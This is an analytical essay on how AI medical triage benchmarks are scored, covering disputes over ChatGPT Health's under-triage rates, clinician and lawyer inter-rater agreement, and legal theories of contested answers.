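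The scale has no level between the emergency department now and a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), so the judges had to score "get seen today" as one or the other. Their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore contingency advice, so they chose C. According to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, every free-text reply that counted as under-triage in these four vignettes recommended same-day care. If an auditor accepts that advice as safe, the under-triage rate for the same replies drops from 50% to zero.

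A patient with DKA who follows the conditional plan will usually end up in the emergency department, because the plan sends them there if their readings are high or they can't check. The plan is still riskier than a plain instruction to go now, because people may put off the check or stop reading at "get seen today". The asthma advice is harder to defend if the patient needs emergency care now, since an urgent care clinic may be closed or unable to help.

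By a keyword count, 60% of the replication's free-form replies to patients' messages made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. In real use, the patient could answer and the advice might change, but a single-message test scores the first reply as if it were the final recommendation.

### Did the advice change, or only the score?

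The replication can't fully answer this, because the models wrote new replies in each format. A model might give less urgent advice in free text, or the judges might underrate advice that is equally urgent. The judges' disagreements show that scoring matters at least somewhat. Six models answered the symptoms-only DKA vignette in its original wording but in free text. One judge classed one of the six replies as emergency advice, and the other classed five that way.

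The researchers also had a physician label 24 replies, deliberately including many that the judges had disagreed on. For each of the 15 most disputed replies, the physician agreed with at least one judge about what the reply literally recommended. But the benchmark accepted the physician's preferred triage level in only six of those 15 cases. Many of the remaining disputes were therefore about medicine rather than how to read the reply.

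In the companion paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. While the model was reading the case, the classifier ranked emergencies above other cases at least 95% of the time. Just before the model answered, this fell to between 80% and 88% in two models and to chance in the third. The drop was about as large before a free reply as before a letter answer, so it doesn't explain the gap between the formats.

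In a simpler experiment in the same paper, the smallest model scored 55% when answering with letters and 72% in free text. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice, its average score with letters rose to 70%, so most of this model's gap seems to come from the original assignment of letters to advice. The two larger models did worse in free text, by 10 and 7 percentage points, though the 7-point difference could be chance.

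The researchers also let the judges use a fifth label, "deferred", for replies that made the triage level depend on missing information. One model gave four such replies. In one, to a patient who mentioned an abnormal blood test, it gave different timescales for mild, moderate and marked abnormalities. The judges had originally labelled that reply B. A physician considered three of the four deferrals appropriate. A four-letter scale can't record deferrals, although they explained little of the gap between formats in these small models.

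Other changes to the prompt can have equally uneven effects. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on an extended set of 78 vignettes from the original study. Limiting the models' reasoning to two or three sentences raised one model's accuracy by 15.4 percentage points and lowered another's by 20.5.

### Other systems and newer models

If the original format alone caused the failure, other systems should fail in it too. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that draws on retrieved medical sources, on the same 960 prompts. Two members of the team had also worked on the original study. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, always in prompts without measurements. It over-triaged 68% of the mildest cases, close to ChatGPT Health's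 65%, which suggests that those vignettes are difficult for any system or have doubtful reference answers.

The anchoring effect also varies between systems. OpenEvidence showed none. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on all 16 versions of the symptoms-only DKA prompt, eight of which included the dismissive comment. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight versions without the comment but in only one of the eight with it, while GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. Anchoring may therefore be a more serious problem in some models than in ChatGPT Health, where it affected only edge cases.

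Free text doesn't always increase under-triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 112 psychiatric vignettes. With a four-level scale, the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). When they instead wrote a one-sentence recommendation that included the timing, the rate was about 4%. A single sentence leaves little room for a conditional plan, which may be why the score didn't drop as it did in the replication. The chatbots were also very cautious, and 97% of their errors on the four-level scale were over-triage. Psychiatric cases differ too much from asthma and DKA for this result to show whether ChatGPT Health has improved.

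### What each side has established

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that in January 2026, ChatGPT Health repeatedly told a patient with worsening asthma to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The format is unlikely to explain all of this. In the original format, the six models in the replication recommended emergency care for the asthma patient with measurements in all 12 responses, while ChatGPT Health did so in three of 16. The study log suggests that ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than most of those in the replication, which may be part of the reason. In the published explanations, ChatGPT Health recommended prompt medical evaluation and didn't tell the patient to go to the emergency department, so they give no sign that it meant D (emergency care) and picked C (24 to 48 hours) by mistake.

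The replication suggests comparing only the baseline versions of the four emergency vignettes, of which ChatGPT Health under-triaged one. This comparison makes it look better than it was, because it answered D for the symptoms-only asthma patient at baseline but C in the other 15 conditions.

ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate also depends on whether the asthma patient needs emergency care now. The three physicians in the original study thought so, citing clinical guidelines, but the physician who audited the replication disagreed. If C were acceptable for the symptoms-only version, ChatGPT Health's rate would fall to 18 of 64 (28%), and the six models' rate with the original prompt would fall to zero. If C were acceptable for both asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health's rate would be 5 of 64 (8%).

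Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that a rate measured in one format can't be taken as how often a system gives dangerous advice, but they haven't shown that ChatGPT Health would have done better in free text. Their second study gives some reason to expect a worse score there, at least with the same scale and judges.

One of the original findings doesn't depend on the letters. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. The researchers tested seven such scenarios in two versions each, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method. The researchers emphasise this difference, but it is weak evidence because nearly all the banners came from one scenario in each group. The inconsistency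 itself is well supported, and disputes about triage levels wouldn't explain it.

The next test should give ChatGPT Health the asthma and DKA cases in both formats and let it ask questions before it answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every system that asks for the same information gets the same answer. If ChatGPT Health then sent the asthma patient to the emergency department, the original format would explain much of the failure. The test would have to use the current version, since OpenAI says it updates the model continuously.

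## How far do clinicians agree on urgency?

Clinicians' agreement on how urgent a case is ranges from almost complete to only a little better than chance. Two studies from 2026 used nearly the same four-level scale, but raters reached a kappa of 0.90 in one and 0.50 in the other. Much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers collected the answers, so a high kappa is weaker support for a set of reference answers than it looks.

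### Ways to set a reference answer

The cheapest method is to ask one physician, but this can't show whether physicians disagree, so the audit's answers can look more certain than they are.

According to Kopka and Feufel, the usual method since 2015 has been for two physicians to rate each case separately and then discuss their differences. This can catch slips and misreadings, but the final answer looks the same whether the physicians agreed at once or one gave way after an argument. These answers can also stay in use for years. Schmieding and colleagues scored apps in 2020 against the 2015 answers, and about 90% of the 51 vignettes in *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* came from earlier audits.

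Auditors can also take the correct answer from guidelines, as in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, so that anyone can check it. But this method starts from a diagnosis that the person at home doesn't have, so the answer for a pulled muscle can be self-care even when the same chest pain could be a heart attack.

A panel of clinicians working independently avoids this problem, provided they see only what was known at the time. For *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior emergency physicians reviewed 657 cases without seeing the nurse's decision or the patient's outcome. Their kappa was 0.72, and they disagreed on 155 cases (24%). They then discussed these cases, without knowing which ratings had differed, and settled each by majority vote.

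A panel also needs a rule for combining its answers. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, found that some audits use the majority answer, some the most severe one, and some whatever the clinicians agree on in discussion. If two of three clinicians choose self-care and one chooses the emergency department, the majority rule gives self-care and the most-severe rule gives emergency care. Some panels consist only of general practitioners (GPs), while others include paramedics, pharmacists or triage nurses.

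### New answers for 139 old vignettes

El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, examined how much a second panel changes the answers. They used 139 vignettes from the Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for British family doctors. Each came with three possible diagnoses and an official triage level. Three outside GPs supplied their own answers without seeing the official ones, and the researchers then merged the two sets.

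The table shows how many vignettes each source placed at each level. The last column is calculated from the published test counts.

| Triage level | Official | GP 1 | GP 2 | GP 3 | Consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 22 | 19 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Primary care | 85 | 72 | 86 | 41 | 87 |
| Urgent care | 32 | 45 | 38 | 83 | 34 |
| Unknown | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outside GPs agreed with the official triage level 74% of the time. Kappa was 0.66 for self-care, 0.44 for urgent care and 0.24 for primary care. The paper also gives 0.66 as the overall kappa, which is probably a mistake, since an overall value should lie between the values for the separate levels.

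Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. The College based its triage level on the most likely diagnosis, while the outside GPs had to use the most severe diagnosis on their list. If the list is indigestion, inflamed rib cartilage and heart attack, with indigestion the most likely, the College would triage for indigestion and the GPs for a heart attack. But all three GPs had the same instruction, and the third still chose urgent care more than twice as often as the second. The third GP either listed dangerous diagnoses more readily or was more cautious about the same ones.

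El-Osta and colleagues then scored the symptom checker Healthily against each set of answers. Its triage accuracy was 43.3% with the official answers and 61.9% with the consolidated ones. The researchers conclude that vignettes are largely unsuitable for benchmarking because a new panel can change the answers.

The new answers may explain only part of that rise. In the results, 127 of 556 tests have no triage advice under the official answers, but only 14 have none under the consolidated ones. Healthily's output was the same in both comparisons, so the number of missing recommendations shouldn't have changed. Among tests with recorded advice, accuracy rises from 56% (241 of 429) to 63% (344 of 542), a gain of about 7 percentage points instead of 19. The reported counts for the official answers and the outside GPs' answers are also identical, which would be unlikely if the two sets differ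 on a quarter of the vignettes.

El-Osta and colleagues also miscalculate the safety figure. They report that 28.6% of Healthily's advice was unsafe, a figure they reached by adding 4.3% of the primary care tests to 24.3% of the urgent ones. By their own counts, Healthily under-triaged 48 of 556 tests, or 8.6%. Healthily funded the study but had no part in its design or analysis. The study's errors don't change the main point, which is that three GPs reading the same vignettes with the same instructions classed very different numbers of cases as urgent.

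### Why one study reached 0.90 and another 0.50

The three physicians who set the reference answers for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* agreed with a kappa of 0.90. In the psychiatric study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 50 clinicians rated 112 vignettes and agreed less, with a kappa of 0.50.

| | ChatGPT Health vignettes | Psychiatric vignettes |
|---|---|---|
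| Raters | 3 physicians, all authors | 50 clinicians recruited online |
| Ratings per vignette | 3 | 5 to 8 |
| Guidance | Compiled medical guidelines | Definitions of the four levels |
| Could a rater give two adjacent levels? | Yes | No |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Borderline vignettes | 30 of 60 | 48 of 112 |

In the psychiatric study, two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level 63.1% of the time on average. Chance alone would produce about 26% agreement, so the kappa is 0.50. The researchers called a vignette clear if at least 75% of its ratings were for one level. They called it an edge case if all the ratings, or all but one, fell within two adjacent levels. This gave 62 clear vignettes, 48 edge cases and two that were neither.

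Letting physicians give a range can change their measured agreement a lot, even when their opinions stay the same. Suppose two physicians both think that 30 of 60 vignettes are clear and that the other 30 lie between two levels. If they can write down both levels, they agree on all 60. If they have to choose one and each toss a coin for the borderline cases, they agree on the 30 clear vignettes and about 15 of the others, or 75%. Ranges can also create disagreement, because one physician may call a case borderline when another doesn't. But the last row of the table suggests that the two sets of vignettes were about equally hard to assign to a single level. The ChatGPT Health physicians agreed strongly partly because they could agree that half of the cases had two reasonable answers.

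Shared guidelines probably also helped the three physicians agree. One of them had compiled the literature for every scenario, with 75 guideline citations from 56 professional societies. Physicians who have all read that diabetic ketoacidosis is an emergency should all rate it as one. Their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines in the same way, but physicians without that literature might not have agreed so closely. For example, the physician who audited the later replication disagreed with them about the asthma patient.

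Clinicians can disagree about urgency even when they use the same scale. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, ambulance and other prehospital raters applied one triage scale to 30 vignettes. Agreement was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. All raters chose the same level for only three vignettes, and nine vignettes received all four triage levels. A general scale leaves more to judgement than a guideline for a specific condition.

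All three physicians were study authors, which probably also matters. They rated the cases independently, but they knew the study's purpose and may have shared ideas about where to draw the line between levels. The psychiatric raters worked alone and never discussed a case. They received $65 a session and spent about 1.7 minutes on each vignette, so they may have disagreed on some cases because they rushed.

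Specialty is a less convincing explanation. In *Be careful with triage in emergency departments*, a French study of 1,578 patients, nurses and physicians agreed better on psychiatric patients (kappa 0.53) than on cardiovascular ones (0.25). The study included only 25 psychiatric patients, so this is weak evidence that psychiatric urgency is easier to judge. But it gives no support to the idea that psychiatric urgency is harder to judge because it depends more on reported thoughts and behaviour than on blood tests. The raters' own specialties could matter more, but Weilnhammer and colleagues had a specific specialty on record for only 12 of their 50 clinicians, including one psychiatrist.

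Even two specialists in the same field can disagree badly about urgency. In *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)*, two ophthalmologists reached a kappa of only 0.22 on the urgency of eye problems. The paper suggests that narrow urgency bands made agreement harder. But using fewer levels doesn't always help, and when the prehospital study merged its four levels into two, alpha fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Chance agreement is usually higher with two levels, so each remaining disagreement lowers alpha more.

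The two 2026 studies differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show how much each difference affects agreement. A better test would have the same clinicians rate the same vignettes with and without guidelines, and with and without the option of giving a range.

### The same chatbots against two references

Weilnhammer and colleagues scored 15 chatbots against two sets of answers. The first set was the triage levels they had chosen before the vignettes were written. GPT-5.4 wrote each vignette to fit a requested level, a separate run of the model reviewed it, and a psychiatrist screened all 112 and rejected none. The second set came from the 50 clinicians.

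| Result for the chatbots | Prespecified levels | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 23 of 415 (5.5%) | 35 of 430 (8.1%) |
| Errors that were over-triage | 763 of 786 (97.1%) | 214 of 251 (85%) |
| Over-triage in the clear vignettes | 36.1% | 23.1% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable in the second row because the figure for the clinicians' ratings covers only the clear vignettes. Both columns cover the same vignettes in the third row.

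The higher under-triage rate comes mainly from five vignettes that GPT-5.4 had written to be less urgent but the clinicians clearly rated as emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged these in 18 of 75 trials (24%), compared with 17 of 355 (4.8%) when both the prespecified level and the clinicians' rating were emergency. In most cases where a chatbot under-triaged relative to the prespecified level, it identified that the person was deteriorating or couldn't look after themselves, but often treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait a day or two.

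The clinicians were also more cautious than the prespecified levels in the middle of the scale. They gave clear ratings to eleven vignettes written as "within a week", and moved five of them up to "within 24 to 48 hours". So some advice that looked like over-triage was what the clinicians would have given too. On the clear vignettes, switching to the clinicians' ratings raised the chatbots' average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, but over-triage was still far more common than under-triage. The ranking of the chatbots also stayed similar (a correlation of 0.87).

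The chatbots largely agreed on which cases were more urgent than others and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues translated each chatbot's labels by a fixed rule, such as reading one level as the level below. This raised average accuracy against the prespecified levels from 51.4% to 68.2% without increasing missed emergencies. They checked the rule on reworded messages about the same vignettes, so it might work less well on new cases. Still, the result fits the idea that much disagreement about urgency is about where to set the thresholds.

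The chatbots' reported confidence was high in 95.6% of the available ratings, although the clinicians had no clear answer for 50 of the 112 vignettes.

On average, a chatbot and a clinician chose the same urgency level 58.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for two clinicians, and the margins of error overlap. But this measure ignores the direction and size of disagreements. The chatbots mostly erred towards more urgent care, which could send many people to hospital needlessly even if chatbots agree with clinicians nearly as often as clinicians agree with each other. The comparison is also imperfect because the clinicians read a case summary, while the chatbots received a message of about 560 words in the voice of the patient or a relative.

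### Does expert agreement cap accuracy?

A system can be more than 63.1% accurate even if two clinicians agree only 63.1% of the time. Suppose three of five raters choose emergency care and two choose an appointment within 48 hours. Of the ten possible pairs of raters, three agree on emergency care and one agrees on the appointment, so pairwise agreement is 40%. But a system that answers "emergency" matches three of the five raters, or 60%, and is scored as correct if the audit uses the majority answer as its reference.

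| How five raters split | Pairwise agreement | Raters matched by the best single answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 to 1 to 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 to 2 to 1 | 20% | 40% |

The same holds for any number of raters. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of clinicians who choose each level, and let m be the largest share. Two clinicians picked at random from a large group agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …. Each term is at most m times its share, and the shares add up to 1, so the sum can't exceed m. The most popular answer therefore matches clinicians at least as often as they match each other. With a 60–40 split, the most popular answer matches 60% of clinicians, while two clinicians match each other 52% of the time. Pairs of the five raters match 40% of the time instead of 52% because no rater can be paired with themselves.

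The psychiatric results also show that chatbots can score above 63.1%. Three of the 15 did so against the prespecified levels, with Grok-4 highest at 71.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the clinician rating on 56 of the 62 vignettes that had a clear one (90%), but by definition these are vignettes on which clinicians mostly agreed.

Disagreement limits scores in another way. If clinicians in general split 60–40 on a vignette and the audit asks only one of them, the more popular answer has a 60% chance of matching the reference. A panel of five will favour that answer about 68% of the time, and a panel of 15 about 79%. A system that always gave the more popular answer would therefore lose marks on such vignettes because of who happened to be on the panel. A larger panel reduces this problem, but it can only establish which answer is more popular.

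None of these limits applies when accuracy is measured against patient outcomes. If clinicians disagree because they estimate the risk differently, a system with better estimates could outperform all of them. But outcome data can't settle a disagreement about how cautious to be.

### Noise or information?

One view is that disagreement is noise that a good procedure should remove. Clinicians misread vignettes, get tired and forget guidelines, and a colleague can point out the mistake. El-Osta and colleagues lean towards this view when they propose adding medical opinions to a set of answers until a consensus emerges. Discussion also gives an audit a way to settle its cases, which it needs to report a single score.

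The other view is that disagreement between clinicians is useful information, which a consensus answer hides. El-Osta and colleagues also make this argument, writing that the differences between the GPs and the College "did not mean that any of the GPs were wrong", because a GP often has several reasonable options to explore with the patient. Painter and colleagues likewise favour a range of acceptable answers. In their example, a patient with ear pain should see a GP within three weeks according to the reference answer, but the symptom checker recommends a pharmacist within one week. That advice is probably safe and a sensible use of resources, but it would count as wrong in an audit that requires an exact match.

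Both views are right about some cases, and the available data can only partly separate them. In the psychiatric study, nearly all the split votes fell on two adjacent levels. Truly borderline cases would produce this pattern, but careless raters would also tend to miss by one level. Asking the same clinicians again a few weeks later would help, because careless mistakes should change between rounds while differences in caution should persist. The third GP in El-Osta's study seems to have been consistently more cautious, or to have read the instructions more strictly, since random slips would be unlikely to double one doctor's count of urgent cases.

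Discussion can't separate mistakes from real disagreement either, if only the final answer is recorded. The emergency physicians who settled their 155 disputed cases by majority vote may have corrected many mistakes, but a vote can also end a disagreement without changing anyone's mind. It would be more informative if the clinicians reviewed everyone's reasons, as in *VariErr NLI*, and then rated the case again in private. If they still split three to two, the auditor should publish the split along with the answer. Weilnhammer and colleagues plan to release their individual ratings, which would let other researchers rescore the chatbots without relying on the 75% rule.

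## Why are legal questions contested, and how far do lawyers agree?

Lawyers disagree partly because the words of a rule don't settle every case, and partly because "the correct answer" can mean several things in law. Measured agreement between lawyers ranges from a kappa of about 0.3 to above 0.9, depending mostly on the task. Few studies seem to have measured whether lawyers agree on triage.

### Four meanings of "correct"

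Suppose a gardener in England agrees over the phone to clear a customer's land for £900. He does the work, but the customer insists the price was £400 and won't pay more. Nothing is in writing, and the gardener asks a chatbot what he should do.

- A contract made by phone is binding, so if he remembers the call correctly, the law requires the customer to pay £900.
- He would have to prove the price in court. With one person's word against another's, a judge may well award him only £400.
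- A competent lawyer might advise him to offer to accept £650, because a hearing would take months and he could lose.
- The customer also manages a block of flats that provides a third of his income. It may serve him best to take the £400 and stay on good terms.

These answers address different questions, so they don't contradict each other. But if an auditor records "he is owed £900" as the reference answer, a system that suggests a settlement loses marks even though its advice may be better.

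Each meaning also has a problem as a standard. Lawyers can disagree about what the law requires. They can only predict what a court would decide, so the best answer is often a probability. Lawyers' advice is easy to collect from a panel, but the panel may be divided. What serves the client depends on facts and preferences that a short vignette may leave out. For triage, competent advice seems the most usable standard, since a good lawyer already considers the law, the likely result and the client's aims.

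The urgency is less contested than the rest of the gardener's problem. He normally has six years to sue over an unpaid contract, so he doesn't need a lawyer tonight under any of the four meanings.

### Hart: a settled core and an uncertain edge

The best-known account of why rules leave cases open is Hart's (1958) *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, which uses the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. Hart argues that a general word like "vehicle" must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, such as a car, or we couldn't use it to communicate. He calls these the "core of settled meaning". Around this core is a "penumbra of debatable cases", including bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes, which resemble a car in some ways but not in others.

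In the penumbra, a judge can't deduce the answer from the rule. The deduction would need the premise that roller skates are vehicles, which is the point in dispute, so the judge has to make a choice. Hart thinks some choices are still better than others. In his view, a decision can be rational without being logically conclusive, and its soundness seems to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be.

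The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that language alone could determine even a rule's core cases. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses his counterexample, a military truck in perfect working order that serves as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that we can't know whether the ban on vehicles in the park covers it without asking what the ban is for. If he is right, an auditor can't identify the clear cases just by checking whether the facts match the words of a rule.

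### Dworkin: hard cases still have right answers

Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines a law that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and the community is deeply divided over whether that makes it sacrilegious. Dworkin argues that the question may well have a right answer before any court rules on it, though most people would probably conclude that it does not.

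Dworkin distinguishes between not knowing the answer and there being no answer. Historians can't establish whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but he either did or he didn't. Dworkin argues that lawyers likewise treat a contract as either valid or not valid, with nothing in between. A legal system could create a third category of "inchoate" contracts that judges may enforce or not as they think best, but he sees no good argument that ours has done so.

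A sceptic may reply that Richard's case is different because there was an event to be right or wrong about. If lawyers know every fact about Tom's contract and still disagree, the sceptic sees nothing that could make one of them right. Dworkin answers with a game in which people discuss David Copperfield as though he had been real. A player may assert something about David if it explains his behaviour in the novel better than its opposite does. No experiment could show whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth, but players can give reasons on each side, some better than others, and competent players might still reasonably disagree. The question of David's blood type has no right answer even within the game, because nothing in the novel bears on it.

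Dworkin thinks law resembles this game. In his account, a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports that claim more strongly than its opposite. One justification can be better than another because it fits more of the settled law or because it is better as political morality. He accepts in *Taking Rights Seriously* that judges must therefore sometimes make judgments of political morality to decide what rights the parties have. He expects ties to be extremely rare in Britain and the United States because developed legal systems contain so much settled law.

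Lawyers with different moral views will rank the justifications differently, and nobody can prove to all of them who is right. Dworkin partly concedes this, and he admits that he hasn't ruled out every sceptical argument. So even if every hard case has a right answer, a panel of lawyers may have no reliable way to find it.

### What an auditor can do on either view

If Hart is right, an auditor can use a single reference answer in the core of a rule and mark other answers as mistakes. In the penumbra, the panel has made a choice that the rule didn't dictate, so a system that chooses differently hasn't necessarily made a legal error. If Dworkin is right, one of the two answers is nearly always mistaken, but it may be the majority's. Either way, the auditor has weak grounds for marking a well-argued minority answer as an error. German examination law similarly bars examiners from marking a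 defensible and consistently argued answer as wrong.

The theories do differ on what a panel gains from discussion. On Dworkin's account, the panel has a reason to keep arguing, because better arguments could bring its members closer to the truth. On Hart's account, discussion in the penumbra can correct misreadings and produce a more sensible choice, but it can't uncover an answer that was already in the rule. The theories also differ on whether a chatbot should say "there is no right answer to this", which Dworkin would nearly always reject. Both could accept "lawyers disagree about this", which is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for advice.

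An auditor can still find errors in answers to contested questions. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests checking the structure of legal arguments that can be neither proved nor disproved. For example, when a court has to balance several constitutional rights, an analysis that ignores any of the affected rights is defective, whichever side it favours.

Some disagreements come from labels that are too fine-grained. In the benchmark from *Validate Your Authority* (2026), models classify how one court treated another's earlier decision. If the reference label is "disagreed with" and a model answers "criticized", the answer counts as an error, although a lawyer might consider it "not wrong". Narrow urgency bands may have caused the same problem for the two ophthalmologists in section six.

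### A judgment is not like an X-ray

In medicine, later evidence sometimes reveals what was wrong. An X-ray can show that the swollen ankle was broken, whatever the clinicians believed beforehand.

A court judgment settles a dispute by authority. The parties must obey it even if most lawyers think the judge misread the law. A higher court may later reverse it, giving the same facts a different official answer. If Hart is right, a ruling in the penumbra partly makes the law it applies, so earlier advice that conflicts with the ruling wasn't necessarily bad. On Dworkin's view, even the final court can be mistaken about the law.

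Results in court also depend on things the adviser couldn't control, so an auditor who scored advice by who won would partly be scoring those things. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a strong written argument may lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one may win because the law clearly favours that side.

Most legal disputes never reach a judgment. *Semi-automatic Triage of Requests for Free Legal Assistance* (Mistica, Lau and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that about 8.5 million Australians have a legal problem each year and only around 4.5 million get any help with it, let alone a court's decision. The disputes that do reach a judgment are probably unusual, because when both sides expect the same result, they have good reason to settle. Test cases taken from published judgments would therefore tend to make the law look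 more contested than it is for most people with a legal problem.

### How far lawyers agree

Researchers have asked lawyers and law students to do very different things, so their agreement figures aren't interchangeable.

Some of the tasks are narrow checks. In *LexPilot* (2026), two legal experts checked whether a chatbot asked a layperson for the missing detail. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two Korean lawyers checked legal reasoning against a prepared list of issues.

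Other tasks required more judgement. The experts in *LexIssue* (2026) identified the disputed issues in Chinese civil cases. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025), trained law students judged whether Czech court decisions were formalistic, meaning roughly that they stuck to the wording of the rules and avoided wider considerations. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), people with legal training judged how likely fictional AI systems were to comply with the European Union's AI Act. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts rated mediations for litigation risk and satisfaction. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) asked whether a passage from a French judgment applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it.

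The table gives kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

| Task | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Check reasoning against a list of issues | *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* | alpha 0.87 |
| Check whether a question asks for the missing detail | *LexPilot* | kappa 0.84 |
| Identify the disputed issues | *LexIssue* | kappa 0.687 |
| Rate compliance with the AI Act | Marino and colleagues | alpha 0.651 |
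| Judge whether a decision is formalistic | Koref and colleagues | kappa 0.65 |
| Rate litigation risk | *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* | kappa 0.613 |
| Rate satisfaction with a mediation | *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* | kappa 0.344 |
| Recognise an unnamed article of the Civil Code | Floro and colleagues | kappa 0.33 |

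The two highest figures come from tasks where someone had already decided what a good answer should contain. Similarly, shared guidelines probably helped the physicians in the ChatGPT Health study agree.

The lowest figure calls for caution for a different reason, which is that the French cases were deliberately hard. Floro and colleagues used only passages that an AI model had flagged as applying an article of law without naming it. Two legal experts labelled all 1,015 passages and agreed on 66.6%. One answered "yes" for 67% and the other for 50%, so they seem to have had different thresholds for saying that a court had applied a rule. A third expert settled the 339 disputes and answered "no" in about 93% of them. Many of the disputes were about whether the court was applying the law or only describing the facts.

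The researchers also gave the experts 100 passages that the AI model had rejected, and this time the experts agreed on 98. Kappa for those 100 would be zero, because one expert answered "no" every time and the other did so 98 times, so they would be expected to agree on 98% by chance. The same people doing the same task can look almost unanimous or deeply divided, depending on which cases they receive and which measure the researchers report.

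The disputed passages were also harder for AI models. Two-thirds of the best system's false alarms were on passages that had divided the experts. However, such passages made up 56% of all those whose final label was "no", so chance alone would have produced much of this pattern.

The AI Act ratings show how much raters' individual habits can affect agreement. Six raters scored 120 documents, three to a document, from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). One rater was consistently strict and another consistently lenient. Without those two, alpha would rise from 0.651 to 0.786. Removing the most extreme raters is bound to raise alpha, so the higher figure overstates agreement, but it suggests that much of the disagreement was about how strict to be. Some disagreements were starker, with one credit-scoring system receiving scores of 1, 5 and 5.

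Koref and colleagues also looked at why their student raters disagreed. The students reached an alpha of about 0.95 on whether a court had relied on earlier cases, which is easy to see on the page, but only about 0.20 on whether it had argued from practical consequences. Extra examples, flowcharts and better definitions helped only a little. Most disagreements had good arguments for either label, and clear mistakes were rare.

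### One grader or seventeen

Law exams provide further evidence, because several graders can read the same answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on such grading, including a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

Here, reliability is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the essays instead of differences between graders. The two figures describe the same level of disagreement. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability:

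R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.58 and k = 17, this gives 9.86 / 10.28 = 0.96, compared with about 0.81 for a panel of three. The 0.96 is high because averaging cancels out much of the graders' individual severity and error. It means that another 17 similar professors would probably give the essays similar average grades, not that the professors agreed with each other.

Nagl also describes 15 scripts from a German mock exam, each graded by 15 or 16 people who had a model solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. Two graders picked at random would usually be much closer. If the grades followed a bell curve, they would typically differ by about two points, which is still enough to matter to a student.

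Yang and colleagues found a similar difference between individual and combined judgements when practising lawyers compared pieces of work. An AI model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time. When the researchers combined the comparisons for each task, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order.

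Averaging a panel's answers works for grades and rankings, but not always for advice. If half the panel would sue and half would settle, the two answers have no average that the client could act on.

### Lawyers reading the same request for help

Few studies seem to have asked several lawyers to advise on or triage the same client's problem. Mistica and colleagues, who worked with Justice Connect, an Australian organisation that links people to free legal help, come closest. They collected labels from 243 lawyers for 4,062 real requests. Up to seven lawyers read each request and chose from 33 options, including "not a legal issue".

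For one request, all three lawyers chose employment, two added litigation, and the third added personal safety. Such differences could affect where the organisation sends someone. But the lawyers were labelling areas of law, which is closer to diagnosis than to triage, so their labels don't show whether they would have agreed on urgency.

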